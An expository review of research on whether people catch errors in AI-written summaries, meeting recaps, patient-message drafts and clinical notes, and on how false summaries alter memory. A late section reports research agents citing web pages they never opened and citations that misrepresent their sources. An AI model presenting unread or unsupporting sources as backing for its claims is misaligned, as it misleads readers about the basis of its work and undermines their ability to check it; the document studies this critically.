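It is also unclear why the summaries made people more eager to buy. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), reports how often four models changed the tone when summarizing 1,000 electronics reviews. Three models did so in about 15% of summaries, and the fourth in 34.5%. But the most common change was from positive to neutral, which should make a product less appealing. For the buying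 experiment, the researchers selected reviews with very positive or very negative conclusions, so the results may not apply to typical reviews. The summaries may also have been more persuasive because they were shorter or clearer.

Live Science's headline adds that the models hallucinated 60% of the time, and the article says this happened when people asked about the reviews. In the earlier version, Alessa and colleagues report a similar figure, 57%, for a different test, in which models judged whether news reports from after their training were true. So the 60% is probably not an error rate for review summaries.

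### Expertise, motivation and enjoyment of thinking

Some people enjoy working through difficult problems, a trait that psychologists call need for cognition. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, people with more of this trait gave lower ratings to major hallucinations but were no better at judging minor ones. They were also more confident in their ratings of every kind of answer. The trait seems to help people judge answers with fairly obvious errors, but when errors are subtle it may only make them more confident in a wrong judgement.

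A little knowledge of a subject can make errors harder to catch. When the chatbot in Yazan and colleagues' study was wrong, people who felt more familiar with the topic were less likely to find the right answer. Average familiarity was only about 2 on a scale of 1 to 7, so most were far from expert. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people, and the chatbot wrongly answered the mosquito. Someone who vaguely remembers that mosquitoes cause many deaths might accept this, although mosquitoes kill by spreading disease and the correct answer was an individual tigress. This fits the partial matching that produces the Moses illusion. Cantor and Marsh found that the illusion is weaker among people with expertise.

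Knowing about AI may help users catch errors in answers about unfamiliar subjects. Yazan and colleagues asked participants how well they understood terms such as "token" and "hallucination". Those who reported understanding more were more likely to answer correctly when the chatbot was wrong, and were not reliably worse when it was right. They did not check more often, so they may have been better at judging what they found. But the researchers did not teach anyone these terms, so the study can't show whether training would have the same effect.

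Even people who know their field can struggle to recognise the tasks AI does badly, according to Blanchard and colleagues, who cite an experiment with management consultants. They also cite a survey of knowledge workers in which people who were more confident in AI reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more. Expertise may therefore encourage checking by making people more confident in themselves, but a tool that usually works well could weaken this effect by making them more confident in AI.

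People do not always check AI answers, even when they have good reason to. Lawyers know how to look up a case and can be fined for citing a false one, yet courts in the United States and Canada have penalised lawyers for citing cases that an AI model invented. A public database of hallucinations in legal proceedings, which Blanchard and colleagues cite, listed 1,434 cases worldwide by 14 May 2026. It cannot be used to calculate a catch rate, because it leaves out the false citations that lawyers found before filing. An invented case can have a plausible name and a real court, so even a lawyer who knows the law well may have no reason to doubt it.

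## Catching errors in summaries of one's own email, meetings and records

People can sometimes check a summary of their own meeting or inbox against memory, which they can't do with an answer about an unfamiliar subject. How much this helps depends on what they remember. They may have taken part in the event being summarized, read the source some time ago, or never read it.

| The manager's position | Example | What could expose a wrong date in the summary |
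|---|---|---|
| Took part | Agreed on 5 June with the agent by phone | Memory of the conversation |
| Read the source earlier | Read all 23 emails three weeks ago | Whatever the manager still remembers of them |
| Never read the source | Has just returned from leave | Only the thread itself, if the manager opens it |

### Owning a message without knowing what it says

Email summaries often describe messages that the user has not read. Gmail places the summary above the thread, so people see it first. They also receive many threads only because a colleague copied them in. A manager returning from leave may have every email about a lease but not know the date in them.

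People know some of the background to their own records. The manager knows which colleague deals with the landlord and roughly what rent the firm can afford, so a summary that named the wrong colleague or multiplied the rent by ten would look odd, but a date that was a week late would not.

People who have read part of a thread can be worse at catching errors in its summary than people who have read none of it. For example, a manager who went on leave before the agent moved the deadline remembers the original date of 12 June. A summary that wrongly gives that date looks more reliable because it matches the manager's memory. A correct summary would look wrong, and the manager could report an error that isn't there.

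A product's overall catch rate therefore depends on how often its users took part in the events being summarized, read the source earlier, or did neither. In an invented example, 100 summaries each contain one error. Users took part in the events behind 10 of them and catch 60% of those errors, or 6. They read the source of another 30 earlier and catch 30%, or 9. They did neither for the remaining 60 and catch 5%, or 3. The overall catch rate is 18%, but a study that tested people only on meetings they had attended would have reported 60%.

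### Recaps of meetings people attended

*Summaries, Highlights, and Action Items* (Asthana, Hilleli and colleagues, 2025) tested AI recaps with seven Microsoft employees, using their own meetings. Each person brought the transcript of a meeting from one or two weeks earlier. The software turned it into a short list of highlights and longer minutes divided into topics. The researchers then asked participants to think aloud while they edited the highlights by correcting inaccurate items, adding missing ones and deleting irrelevant ones.

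Six of the seven participants said that some of the highlights did not matter to them. One objected that the recap had picked out a tiny fix as a task when it was not the main one. Someone who had not been at the meeting could hardly have noticed this kind of error, because the fix was a real task and only its prominence was wrong. The participants noticed because they knew their own priorities, so taking part in an event seems to help people recognise misplaced emphasis.

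It is less clear how well they could recognise wrong facts. One participant called the summaries accurate and also valued them for "jogging my memory", and four people found them useful as reminders. Someone who needs a recap to remember a meeting has little memory of their own to check it against. Attending a meeting also doesn't guarantee knowing what was said, since one participant had joined while driving and could pay only partial attention.

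The study can't provide a catch rate. Asthana and colleagues were comparing two designs, so they didn't plant known errors in the software's output, and they told people to look for inaccuracies. The software also used older, smaller language models than current products do. The paper cites earlier research by Whittaker and colleagues, which found that people who skimmed meeting transcripts missed the overall picture but were overconfident about what they remembered.

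### A nap that never happened

*An Open Book, On Whose Terms?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a study of one mother and her son, provides the best evidence that people catch errors about their own lives. The mother, who was 81 and lived alone, had 33 sensors in her apartment and a smartwatch. For three months, a language model turned the data into a daily summary for her son. She saw each summary about an hour before he did and could delete sentences or add a message. She opened the summary on 86 of 90 days.

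In July, a summary of a woman's activities wrongly included a nap on Monday, when she had been at the doctor's, and a yoga class she had not attended. She noticed both errors and wrote to her son, "Monday I did NOT take a nap". She didn't need to check a source because she remembered what she had done, as a patient might when reading the notes of a recent appointment.

Her son had almost no chance of noticing that the reported nap was false. His mother napped every day in the early afternoon, and they usually spoke by phone once a week, so nothing in the summary would have looked unusual unless she had told him about the appointment. The researchers had recently instructed the model to match sensor readings to her routine, and it apparently labeled some movement around that time as her usual nap. This made the error even harder to notice, because her son would also have assumed she was napping.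 A researcher had looked over the summary for clear faults before releasing it.

When colleagues share an AI recap of a meeting, those who attended may notice that it assigns a task to the wrong person. Those who missed the meeting need the recap most but are least able to correct it, and they will find the mistake believable if the person named usually does such tasks.

The mother also caught omissions. She walked her dog three times a day, and after a summary mentioned one walk, she expected all three and complained when the noon walk was missing. She could check the summary against her fixed routine, but few email threads have a similar list of what a summary should include.

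She also objected to summaries that were factually correct. At the first interview she thought they were inaccurate, but when she went through several days with the researchers, she confirmed only one error, a summary that wrongly described her going back to sleep after 5:30 one morning. Her main complaint was that the summaries made it look like she did "absolutely nothing". Most of the sensors were indoors, so the summaries included a lot about the kitchen and little about her walks. An evaluator who counted only false statements would have recorded her objections as false alarms, although the summaries did have the wrong emphasis.

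Taking part in an event does not help people check details they never perceived. A son noticed some unusually low breathing readings that his mother had missed in the summary, and she could not have known from experience whether they were correct.

### Errors people recognised and left alone

The mother did not correct everything she caught. According to one summary, she had woken at 4 a.m. She told the researchers that the movement was probably her dog, which a storm had frightened, but she neither deleted the sentence nor told her son. A summary described her as restful on a day when she was ill. She left it in ("why would I bother") and messaged him about her cough and fever instead.

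Conversely, some of her deletions had nothing to do with errors. She removed 10 sentences in three months, including one about a rise in her heart rate, which she probably deleted to avoid worrying her son. The number of deletions is therefore a poor estimate of how many errors she found. A software company that treats edits to its summaries as error reports faces the same problem.

At first she enjoyed finding out "what kind of mistakes it made", but by the fourth interview the mistakes annoyed her, and she said she would probably have to accept them. She kept reporting errors, but the study's researchers regularly asked her about them. Someone using an ordinary product might well stop reporting errors at that point.

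Li and colleagues argue that her steady reports make her a reasonably reliable judge of the summaries. The reports show that she often noticed errors, but not how many she missed, because the only other check was the researchers' own review. She was also an unusually good checker, because her life was regular, each summary was at most about a day old, and she liked finding faults. Her case and the seven Microsoft employees show that people sometimes catch errors in summaries of their own material, but they are far too few, and too well placed, to show what share of errors ordinary users catch.

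### How a summary can change what people remember

A false summary can also alter the memory that people would use to check it. Misleading information that people receive after an event makes their later memory of it less accurate, which psychologists call the *misinformation effect*.

SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes experiments from 1974 in which Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going. People gave higher speeds when asked about cars that "smashed" into each other than when the question used a milder verb such as "hit". A week later, those who had heard "smashed" were more likely to say they had seen broken glass, although the film showed none.

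In 1978 Loftus, Miller and Burns showed people slides of a car hitting a pedestrian at a junction, then gave some of them false information about the road sign. Across the whole series of experiments, with 1,242 participants, false information made people less accurate at recognising what they had seen. It reduced accuracy more when given just before the memory test than immediately after the slides, probably because people's memory of the sign had faded by then and they were less able to notice the contradiction.

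In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) repeated this experiment with AI summaries. Participants watched a 25-second animated video in which a red car approached a junction, turned and hit a pedestrian. Some saw a stop sign at the junction and others a yield sign. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary of the video and answered 12 two-choice questions about it. The results cover 328 people.

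Among people who read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those whose summary named the wrong sign. People correctly remembered whether it was day or night in the video 96.6% of the time, so they had not forgotten the whole video.

Guessing alone would have produced about 50% wrong answers, so the misleading summary must have led some people to the wrong answer. If guesses split evenly between the two signs, they don't affect the gap between 55.2% wrong and 44.8% right, so people who followed the summary outnumbered those who kept to what they had seen by about 10 percentage points.

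The 44.8% is also a rough upper limit on the share of people who caught the error, since anyone who recognised that the summary had the wrong sign would presumably have answered correctly. The real share is probably lower, because some people would have guessed right. If 40% of people were guessing, for example, and half of them guessed right, only about 25% would have known the answer.

The misleading summary probably caused only part of the 39-point difference between the groups, because the accurate summary reminded people of the right sign and so probably raised their score. For example, if people without any summary would have scored 70%, the accurate summary added about 14 points and the misleading one took away about 25. Some participants may also never have noticed the sign, in which case the summary filled a gap instead of replacing a memory. That distinction matters for theories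 of memory, but the reader can't catch the error in either case.

*Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (Neuroscience News, 2026) reports that participants accepted the false detail equally often whether they believed a person or an AI had written the summary. Their trust in AI and familiarity with it also made no difference. Labeling a summary as AI-written might still prompt some people to open the source, but these participants had only their memory to rely on.

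### Planted errors and the ones models make

The researchers created the misleading summaries in this experiment by taking AI summaries, removing sentences about details that differed between the two videos, and inserting AI-written text about the other version. This gave them one known error to compare across groups, but the 44.8% therefore applies to a swapped detail rather than to errors a model would make by itself.

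To measure the models' errors, the researchers separately asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to write factual summaries of at least 300 words. Each model summarised each of the two videos five times, making 20 summaries. According to SmarterArticles, every summary contained between 7 and 21 mistakes, 65% contained critical inaccuracies, and 60% contained invented material. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the central details, and 19 of the 20 didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian.

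These figures come from two short animations and a single prompt, and one of the models was a lightweight model from 2025. Video is also harder for a model to summarise than a thread of emails, so the rates don't apply to email summaries.

The most striking error that occurred naturally was thus an omission, while the memory experiment tested a substitution. People who had watched the collision would probably notice if a summary left it out, since little else happened in the video. The sign was a background detail that viewers had no reason to remember. The mother and Sim and colleagues' participants were all reading about something they had seen or done a day or two before. The difference between a main event and a background detail helps explain why she caught the false nap while many of them missed the wrong sign. She had gone across town to the doctor's herself, which would be hard to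 confuse with a nap.

Meeting attendees should be fairly good at catching a summary's errors about a decision that people argued over for half an hour, but poor at catching errors about a figure that someone mentioned once. Many deadlines, prices and names also come up only once, so attendees should be poor at catching errors in those too.

When people check a recap probably matters as well. If false information does more harm once memory has faded, it is better to check a recap on the day of the meeting, while people still remember what was said. Someone who opens it three weeks later to find out what the team agreed is more likely to remember the error as fact than to notice it. If the whole team has read the same faulty recap, asking a colleague may not help, because the colleague's memory may have changed in the same way.

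### Summaries of something read earlier

People who have read a source have usually paid attention to its wording, but they did not experience the events it describes. In a study by Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, 432 people read an accurate account of a domestic-violence incident. A day later they read an AI-generated police report of the same incident, which was either accurate or contained misinformation. The misinformation significantly impaired their memory and changed how they judged the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

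The researchers also tested two safeguards. Some participants looked for errors in the report, and others watched footage from an officer's body camera. Both safeguards were largely effective, although *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), a conference abstract by the same team, described the protection as partial. The footage gave people a source to compare with the report. Looking for errors may have worked because participants had read the true account only the day before. It could do little to help a manager check a summary of an email thread they have never read.

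*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) found a weaker effect in an experiment on news articles with 180 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the procedure in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*. Each person read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain, then did a short unrelated task. One group went straight to the memory test. The others first read an honest or a misleading AI summary of the article, or discussed the article with an honest or a misleading chatbot. The test asked whether each of 15 points had appeared in the original article. Ten were key points from it and five were misinformation.

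People who talked to the misleading chatbot reported the most false memories and remembered the fewest true points. Those who read the misleading summary reported slightly more false memories than the control and honest groups, but the difference could have been due to chance.

This does not show that misleading summaries are harmless, because each group had only 36 people. A comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation, and would often miss a smaller one. Participants had also read the article only a few minutes earlier, so many may still have remembered it well enough not to be misled by the summary. Spearing and colleagues used larger groups, waited a day, and found clear harm. The experiments also differ in other ways, including the texts and the false details, so the delay may not be the whole explanation.

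The chatbot's stronger effect matters for email assistants that answer questions. A manager who reads a wrong date once may forget it, but a manager who asks the assistant about the deadline, the penalty for missing it and the steps to take before then could see the same wrong date in every answer and think about it each time.

Both experiments probably overestimate how well people catch errors in summaries of their old email. Someone who searches an inbox for the terms of a contract may have read the message months ago, among dozens of others that day. Unlike the participants, that person can reopen the message, but has less reason to do so if the wrong detail now feels familiar.

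### Errors in messages the user has not read

When users haven't read the source, most of the available evidence is individual cases that someone noticed and reported. In emailexpert's *Your Inbox Shouldn't Hallucinate Flight Changes*, Andrew Bonar, the site's co-founder, describes opening Gmail to check a flight booking. An AI-generated card above the email showed a departure at 1:15 PM in red, with 3:20 PM struck through, as if the airline had moved the flight earlier. The airline had changed nothing, and the struck-through times belonged to the return flight, which was in the same email.

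Bonar believed the card at first, and looked up whether the airline owed compensation for the change and whether bad weather might explain it. The article does not say what revealed the error, but the card contained one clue, a flight time of 25 minutes. Bonar doubts that people in a hurry would check it.

A traveller who knew the booking could still have missed the error. Someone who remembers the right time may notice if a summary states a wrong one, but if the summary says the time has changed, they may conclude that the time they remember is out of date. In the lease example, a manager who had personally agreed to the 5 June deadline might likewise accept a summary saying that the parties had since moved it to 12 June, because deadlines do move.

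In December 2024 the BBC complained to Apple that an iPhone summary of BBC notifications falsely reported that a murder suspect had shot himself. The BBC could recognise the error because it had published the original story, but a person glancing at a locked phone saw only a plausible headline under the name of a trusted broadcaster. Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps in January 2025, after further errors.

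In both cases, whoever reported the problem was unusually well equipped to do so. Bonar works in the email business and had a website on which to publish the story, and the BBC knew exactly what it had written. News summaries also go to many phones at once, so one attentive reader or publisher can expose an error for everybody. A summary of a private thread has perhaps one reader and no publisher to check it.

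Errors that nobody catches leave no such record. A traveller who trusted the flight card would have reached the airport early, found the flight listed at its usual time and perhaps assumed that the airline had changed it back. They would have had no reason to complain to Google. Published cases show that these errors occur and that people sometimes catch them, but we can't tell from them what share of errors people catch.

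### A test in people's own inboxes

None of these studies measured how often people catch errors in summaries of their own email. The memory experiments used material that the researchers supplied, and the studies of people's own lives and meetings included no planted errors. A controlled test would need summaries of participants' own email that contain errors the researchers know about.

Volunteers could use a research version of their email program for two weeks. It would summarise their real threads and change one detail in one in 25 summaries, but leave the emails unchanged. Participants would do an ordinary task, such as noting what they need to do next for each thread. The researchers would tell them beforehand that the study might withhold some information about its purpose, and would explain the planted errors afterwards.

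The program's logs would show whether each person had written in the thread, opened all its messages or opened none of them. The logs would slightly overstate what people know, because people don't read every message they open. Threads that the person had only partly read should form a separate group, since an outdated memory can make a wrong summary look right. If each person saw one planted error, the study would need 960 people to get around 320 errors in each of the three main groups. Together they would read 24,000 summaries.

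For safety, the researchers would have to avoid changing medical, legal or financial details, and the program would need to correct each error before the participant could act on it. Even a correction might not be enough, because Sim and colleagues' results suggest that a false detail can stay in memory. Trivial details, such as who will bring the agenda, would be safest to change, but people may pay less attention to them than to a deadline.

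Omissions need a different procedure, because only the owner of an inbox can say which facts are important. The program could leave one fact out of a summary, then show that fact to the participant at the end of the study and ask whether the summary should have included it. The researchers would count only the omissions the participant judged important.

The study should also include some threads without summaries and ask participants about details in them, such as a date or who agreed to do a task. This would measure how much people know about their own email when no summary has reminded or misled them. If they could recall only a fifth of the details in threads they had read a month earlier, they would catch few errors from memory alone in summaries of those threads, and any large improvement would require getting them to open the messages.

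## Clinicians checking AI drafts in their own inboxes and notes

Medicine comes closest to providing such a test. Many patients now message their doctors through an online portal, where a language model drafts a reply for the doctor to edit and send. Other software records a visit and drafts the note for the patient's file. In both cases, researchers can compare the draft with what the clinician sent or signed.

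Clinicians should be good at catching errors in AI drafts because they know the subject, have often seen the patient, and have a professional duty to review whatever goes out under their name. Someone reading an email summary may have none of these advantages, so if clinicians miss many errors, most other users probably do too.

Time pressure could offset some of those advantages, though. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which clinicians dealt with up to 20 messages and spent 50 minutes in their inbox each day, more than a third of it outside working hours. An office worker with two threads to read may check them more patiently.

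A duty to review does not guarantee a full review either. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital. The 56 who used AI at least weekly for documents such as discharge letters said they checked an average of 70% of its output line by line. People who trusted AI more tended to check less (a correlation of −0.31).

Expertise also only partly protects against automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures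 were 82% and 46%.

### A simulated inbox

Biro and colleagues tested doctors on patient messages in a simulation, which they published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025. As Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports, 20 practising primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to common patient messages. Four of the drafts contained significant errors:

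- One misspelt the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed the errors in two thirds of the four faulty drafts on average. Each error got past at least 13 of them, and only one physician corrected all four drafts. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited.

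Even so, in a survey afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% trustworthy, 75% safe to use and 70% accurate, and 80% said the drafts reduced their mental workload. A hospital that judged the tool by this survey would have concluded that it was working well.

Biro and colleagues scored the final messages, so a physician who noticed an error but left it in counted as missing it. Some physicians may have done this with the misspelt medicine, if the intended name was obvious. This is much less likely with the blood clot or the ketoacidosis, because a physician who recognised either emergency would almost certainly have changed the reply. Only five of the 20 physicians addressed the ketoacidosis. The child's symptoms were in the message they were answering, but they had to think of the diagnosis themselves, and the draft offered a plausible alternative.

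The researchers suggest that vigilance may have declined because most drafts were sound. Reviewing eighteen messages is a short task compared with Mackworth's two-hour sessions, so the prevalence effect or trust in the drafts seems a likelier explanation than fatigue.

The result is imprecise. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 43% to 82%. The share could also be higher or lower in real work than in the simulation. Physicians at work may know the patient and have more reason to be careful. But serious errors may be rarer in practice than in the simulation, where 22% of drafts contained a significant error, and that would make them harder to catch. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of simulated cancer patients in which about 7% of drafts posed a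 risk of severe harm or death.

### Drafts in real inboxes

Clinicians often ignore AI drafts. In the live American trials that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used between 12% and 36% of drafts. In one of these trials, they used only 2.6% with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that clinicians in live trials nearly always had to edit the drafts they used.

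Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital for 16 weeks in 2024. The clinicians sent 919 messages, and could start each from a GPT-4 draft or a blank reply. They chose the draft for 529 (58%). Only 227 of these replies, a quarter of all messages sent, matched the draft's wording by 10% or more. A typical reply in this group kept 86% of the draft's words. In the other 302, clinicians replaced nearly everything, and the researchers suspect that some had opened the draft by mistake.

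The drafts did not save time. Clinicians who kept a substantial part of the draft typically spent 14 seconds less on writing than those who started from a blank reply, but took 19 seconds longer to begin. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern among 122 physicians in California. Access to drafts led the physicians to spend 22% more time reading before they replied, and did not reliably reduce the time they spent replying. They may have used the extra time to check the draft, or just to read it.

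Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues measured wording and time but did not count errors in the drafts or the replies, so their data can't show whether clinicians caught any. They interpret their results as a sign of safe use.

Clinicians reject drafts for being too long, generic or effusive as well as for being wrong, and any rejection prevents the draft's errors from reaching the patient. But they have little reason to reject a draft that sounds right and contains one serious mistake, and such drafts are probably the most dangerous.

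AI drafts may contain many errors for clinicians to catch. In Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues' *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), a physician compared 100 drafts from Stanford's portal with the patients' records, using a list of 59 kinds of error, and found at least one error in 57 of them. The share among all drafts is probably lower, because the researchers deliberately included many drafts that an AI checker had flagged. The list also covered faults of tone and clarity, but most of the errors the physician found concerned clinical reasoning.

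### What an edit shows

Edits to AI drafts, like the mother's deletions in Li and colleagues' study, are a poor measure of how many errors people catch. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, at least 65% of the physicians missed each error, but no more than 45% sent the faulty draft unedited. At least four of the 20 physicians must therefore have edited each faulty draft and left the error in, so counting edits would make them look like careful reviewers.

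Clinicians edit AI drafts for many reasons besides correcting errors. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine eye surgeons in India to answer 144 patient questions about cataract surgery. The surgeons answered some from scratch, edited AI-drafted answers to others, and told the AI how to revise its drafts for the rest. The researchers counted 142 changes across the two methods that used drafts. Sixty-three removed unnecessary detail, 43 added something, 27 corrected a wrong or ambiguous statement, and nine reworded or reorganised the text.

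Some of these corrections mattered. One draft said that no needle goes into the eye during the operation, and a surgeon changed this to say that some steps do use needles. But when surgeons could edit the text directly, they left 110 of 144 drafts untouched, and not always because they agreed with them. One surgeon would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left a draft that said one week because it was "not completely wrong".

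Light checking did not make the answers worse overall. Other surgeons, who rated the answers without knowing how they had been produced, judged 14 of those written from scratch to be harmful, compared with seven of the edited drafts. But the answers written from scratch were only about a quarter as long, and some may have seemed harmful because they left out a warning. Skitka's students also did better overall with an aid, even though they often followed its mistakes.

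Edits to visit notes more often concern medical facts. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 713 edited passages in 200 notes by 73 clinicians. Forty percent of the passages involved changes to tests or procedures, 30% to symptoms and 27% to medication, while only 7% involved changes of tone or certainty. These clinicians were clearly reading for content, but some of the edits only made a correct statement more specific, such as changing "cramping" to "cramping at night". The researchers chose notes that clinicians had edited and did not look for remaining errors. Measuring the share of errors clinicians catch requires checking the final notes against the visits themselves.

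### How dictated notes became more accurate

*For the record* (2026), a review by O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues of software that drafts notes from speech, gives a much more encouraging result. It reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Taken at face value, this suggests that clinicians catch nearly nine in ten errors, though O'Kane and colleagues warn that omissions may be particularly difficult to identify.

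The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), a study of 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated in 2016, years before generative AI reached clinics. Speech recognition software turned each recording into text. A professional medical transcriptionist then corrected the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own careful transcript of each recording and compared all three versions of the note with it.

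| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors in total |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 138 of 217 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 of 217 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 of 217 (7.8%) | 21 |

Transcriptionists reduced the number of significant errors by 427, or 91%. The physicians' review then reduced the remaining 41 by 20, or 49%, which is closer to the one-third catch rate in the simulation than to the transcriptionists' 91%.

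Some physicians evidently signed notes without reading them closely. When transcriptionists could not make out a word, they left a row of question marks for the physician to fill in. Sixteen signed notes still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Anyone who looked at the page could have seen the marks, whereas a plausible false statement is harder to notice.

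The transcriptionists had several advantages over the physicians in the simulation. Correcting the text was their whole job, and they had a recording to compare it with. They also had good reason to expect errors, because 96% of the software's notes contained at least one and the average was 38 per note. In the simulation, 14 of the 18 drafts had no significant error, so a physician could read several in a row without seeing one.

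Speech recognition errors are also often easier to see. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the software turned the drug lamotrigine into "layman will try". Others were harder to spot, such as an added "no" that reversed a finding. Current AI software can make both kinds of error. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes one such tool in a Dutch-speaking clinic, which turned the name of a stomach medicine into the Dutch word for plant care. The cardiologists also caught a draft that advised a patient to continue chemotherapy when the patient had only described a history of cancer. That sentence would have looked normal to anyone who had not been at the visit.

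### Notes from AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a visit and drafts the note, which usually only the physician reviews. In Taylor, Jost and colleagues' *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), 31 physicians in California used a scribe for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024. They rated 356 of the drafts for errors, typically about four hours after the visit.

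The physicians reported omissions in 18% of these drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, and details from the visit that the scribe had wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. They judged that 5.3% of the drafts contained an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. Physicians can therefore notice omissions when they remember the visit and are asked on a form whether the draft left out anything they would have included, but they aren't asked this in ordinary use.

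Taylor and colleagues did not compare the drafts with recordings, so these figures omit errors that the physicians overlooked. The researchers also did not check the signed notes. Of the 960 notes with editing data, physicians left 15% unchanged. This could be reasonable, because they found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they rated. But the average share of words that each physician changed ranged from 2% to 69%, and differences in the drafts alone probably don't explain such a wide range.

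If 5.3% of all 7,545 drafts had a potentially serious error, roughly 400 drafts did. If physicians corrected half of these, as in Zhou and colleagues' study, they would have signed about 200 notes with a potentially serious error. If they caught only a third, as in the simulation, they would have signed about 270.

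## Showing the source beside the claim

The transcriptionists who removed 91% of the significant errors from dictated medical notes had a recording to compare with the text. People who use AI summaries usually have the source too, but they must find the right passage and often don't try. Designers can shorten the search by showing the evidence next to the claim. The table compares four ways of doing this, using the lease summary that gives the deadline as 12 June instead of 5 June.

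| What the reader gets | How software produces it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A link to the whole document | The model names the thread or page it used | The manager must read as far as the seventeenth email |
| Retrieved passages | A search program ranks paragraphs by how well they match the answer | Emails that mention 12 June rank above the one that changes the date |
| A *provenance link*, from a phrase in the summary to the passage it came from | A model splits the summary into claims and matches each to a passage | The link leads to the agent's first email, which does say 12 June |
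| An AI explanation | A model reads the source and writes why the answer is right | The explanation cites the first email and makes a good case for the wrong date |

The lease error is hard for all four because an outdated email supports it. Software that looks only for support will find some.

### Links to whole documents

A cited page can be on the right subject and still not support the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports with web citations. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. A language model made these judgements and counted unclear cases as unsupported, so the true support rates may be somewhat higher.

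More searching made the citations worse. As Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their cited sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and led to relevant pages, so a reader who only glanced at them would not have noticed the decline.

Newer models often cite pages they have not opened. According to *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 opened at most 2.3% of the pages it cited, and OpenAI's Sol opened between 16% and 30%. For the rest, the models relied on search result snippets, which may be enough to support a claim but can also be out of date. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), answers based only on snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model had opened a page and cited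 it.

A citation that misrepresents its source can alert a reader who opens it to an error in the answer. *Retrieved but Not Read* reports that, on questions that asked for a source, 27 of 33 citations in outdated answers misrepresented the cited page, compared with 6 of 694 in current answers. A mismatch between answer and page was therefore a strong sign of error. It was a much weaker sign in Oumi's test of Google's AI Overviews, where more than half of the correct answers were not supported by their sources.

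### Phrase-level links in medical notes

An email assistant can always link to the right thread, so its users mainly need help finding the right passage. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) tested provenance links on patients' medical notes. The software showed a summary beside the original note, and when a reader pointed at a claim in the summary, it highlighted the matching passage in the note.

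GPT-4 wrote each summary, split it into small claims and matched each claim to a passage. The links therefore show where a claim has support, which may not be the text that led the model to write it. A claim with no link may have no basis in the note, and a false claim may link to a passage that contradicts it. For example, one summary said a doctor had requested tests to monitor blood pressure, but the linked passage said the patient's hypertension was stable and the current treatment should continue.

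Medical experts checked 159 links from 10 notes and found 129 (81%) completely correct. Another 18 led to passages that differed slightly in meaning from the claim, and 12 were wrong. Most of the wrong links came from hallucinations in the summary, which have no correct passage to link to. Others led to only one of two relevant sentences. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a wrong link could make readers trust a false claim more, because a highlighted passage looks like proof.

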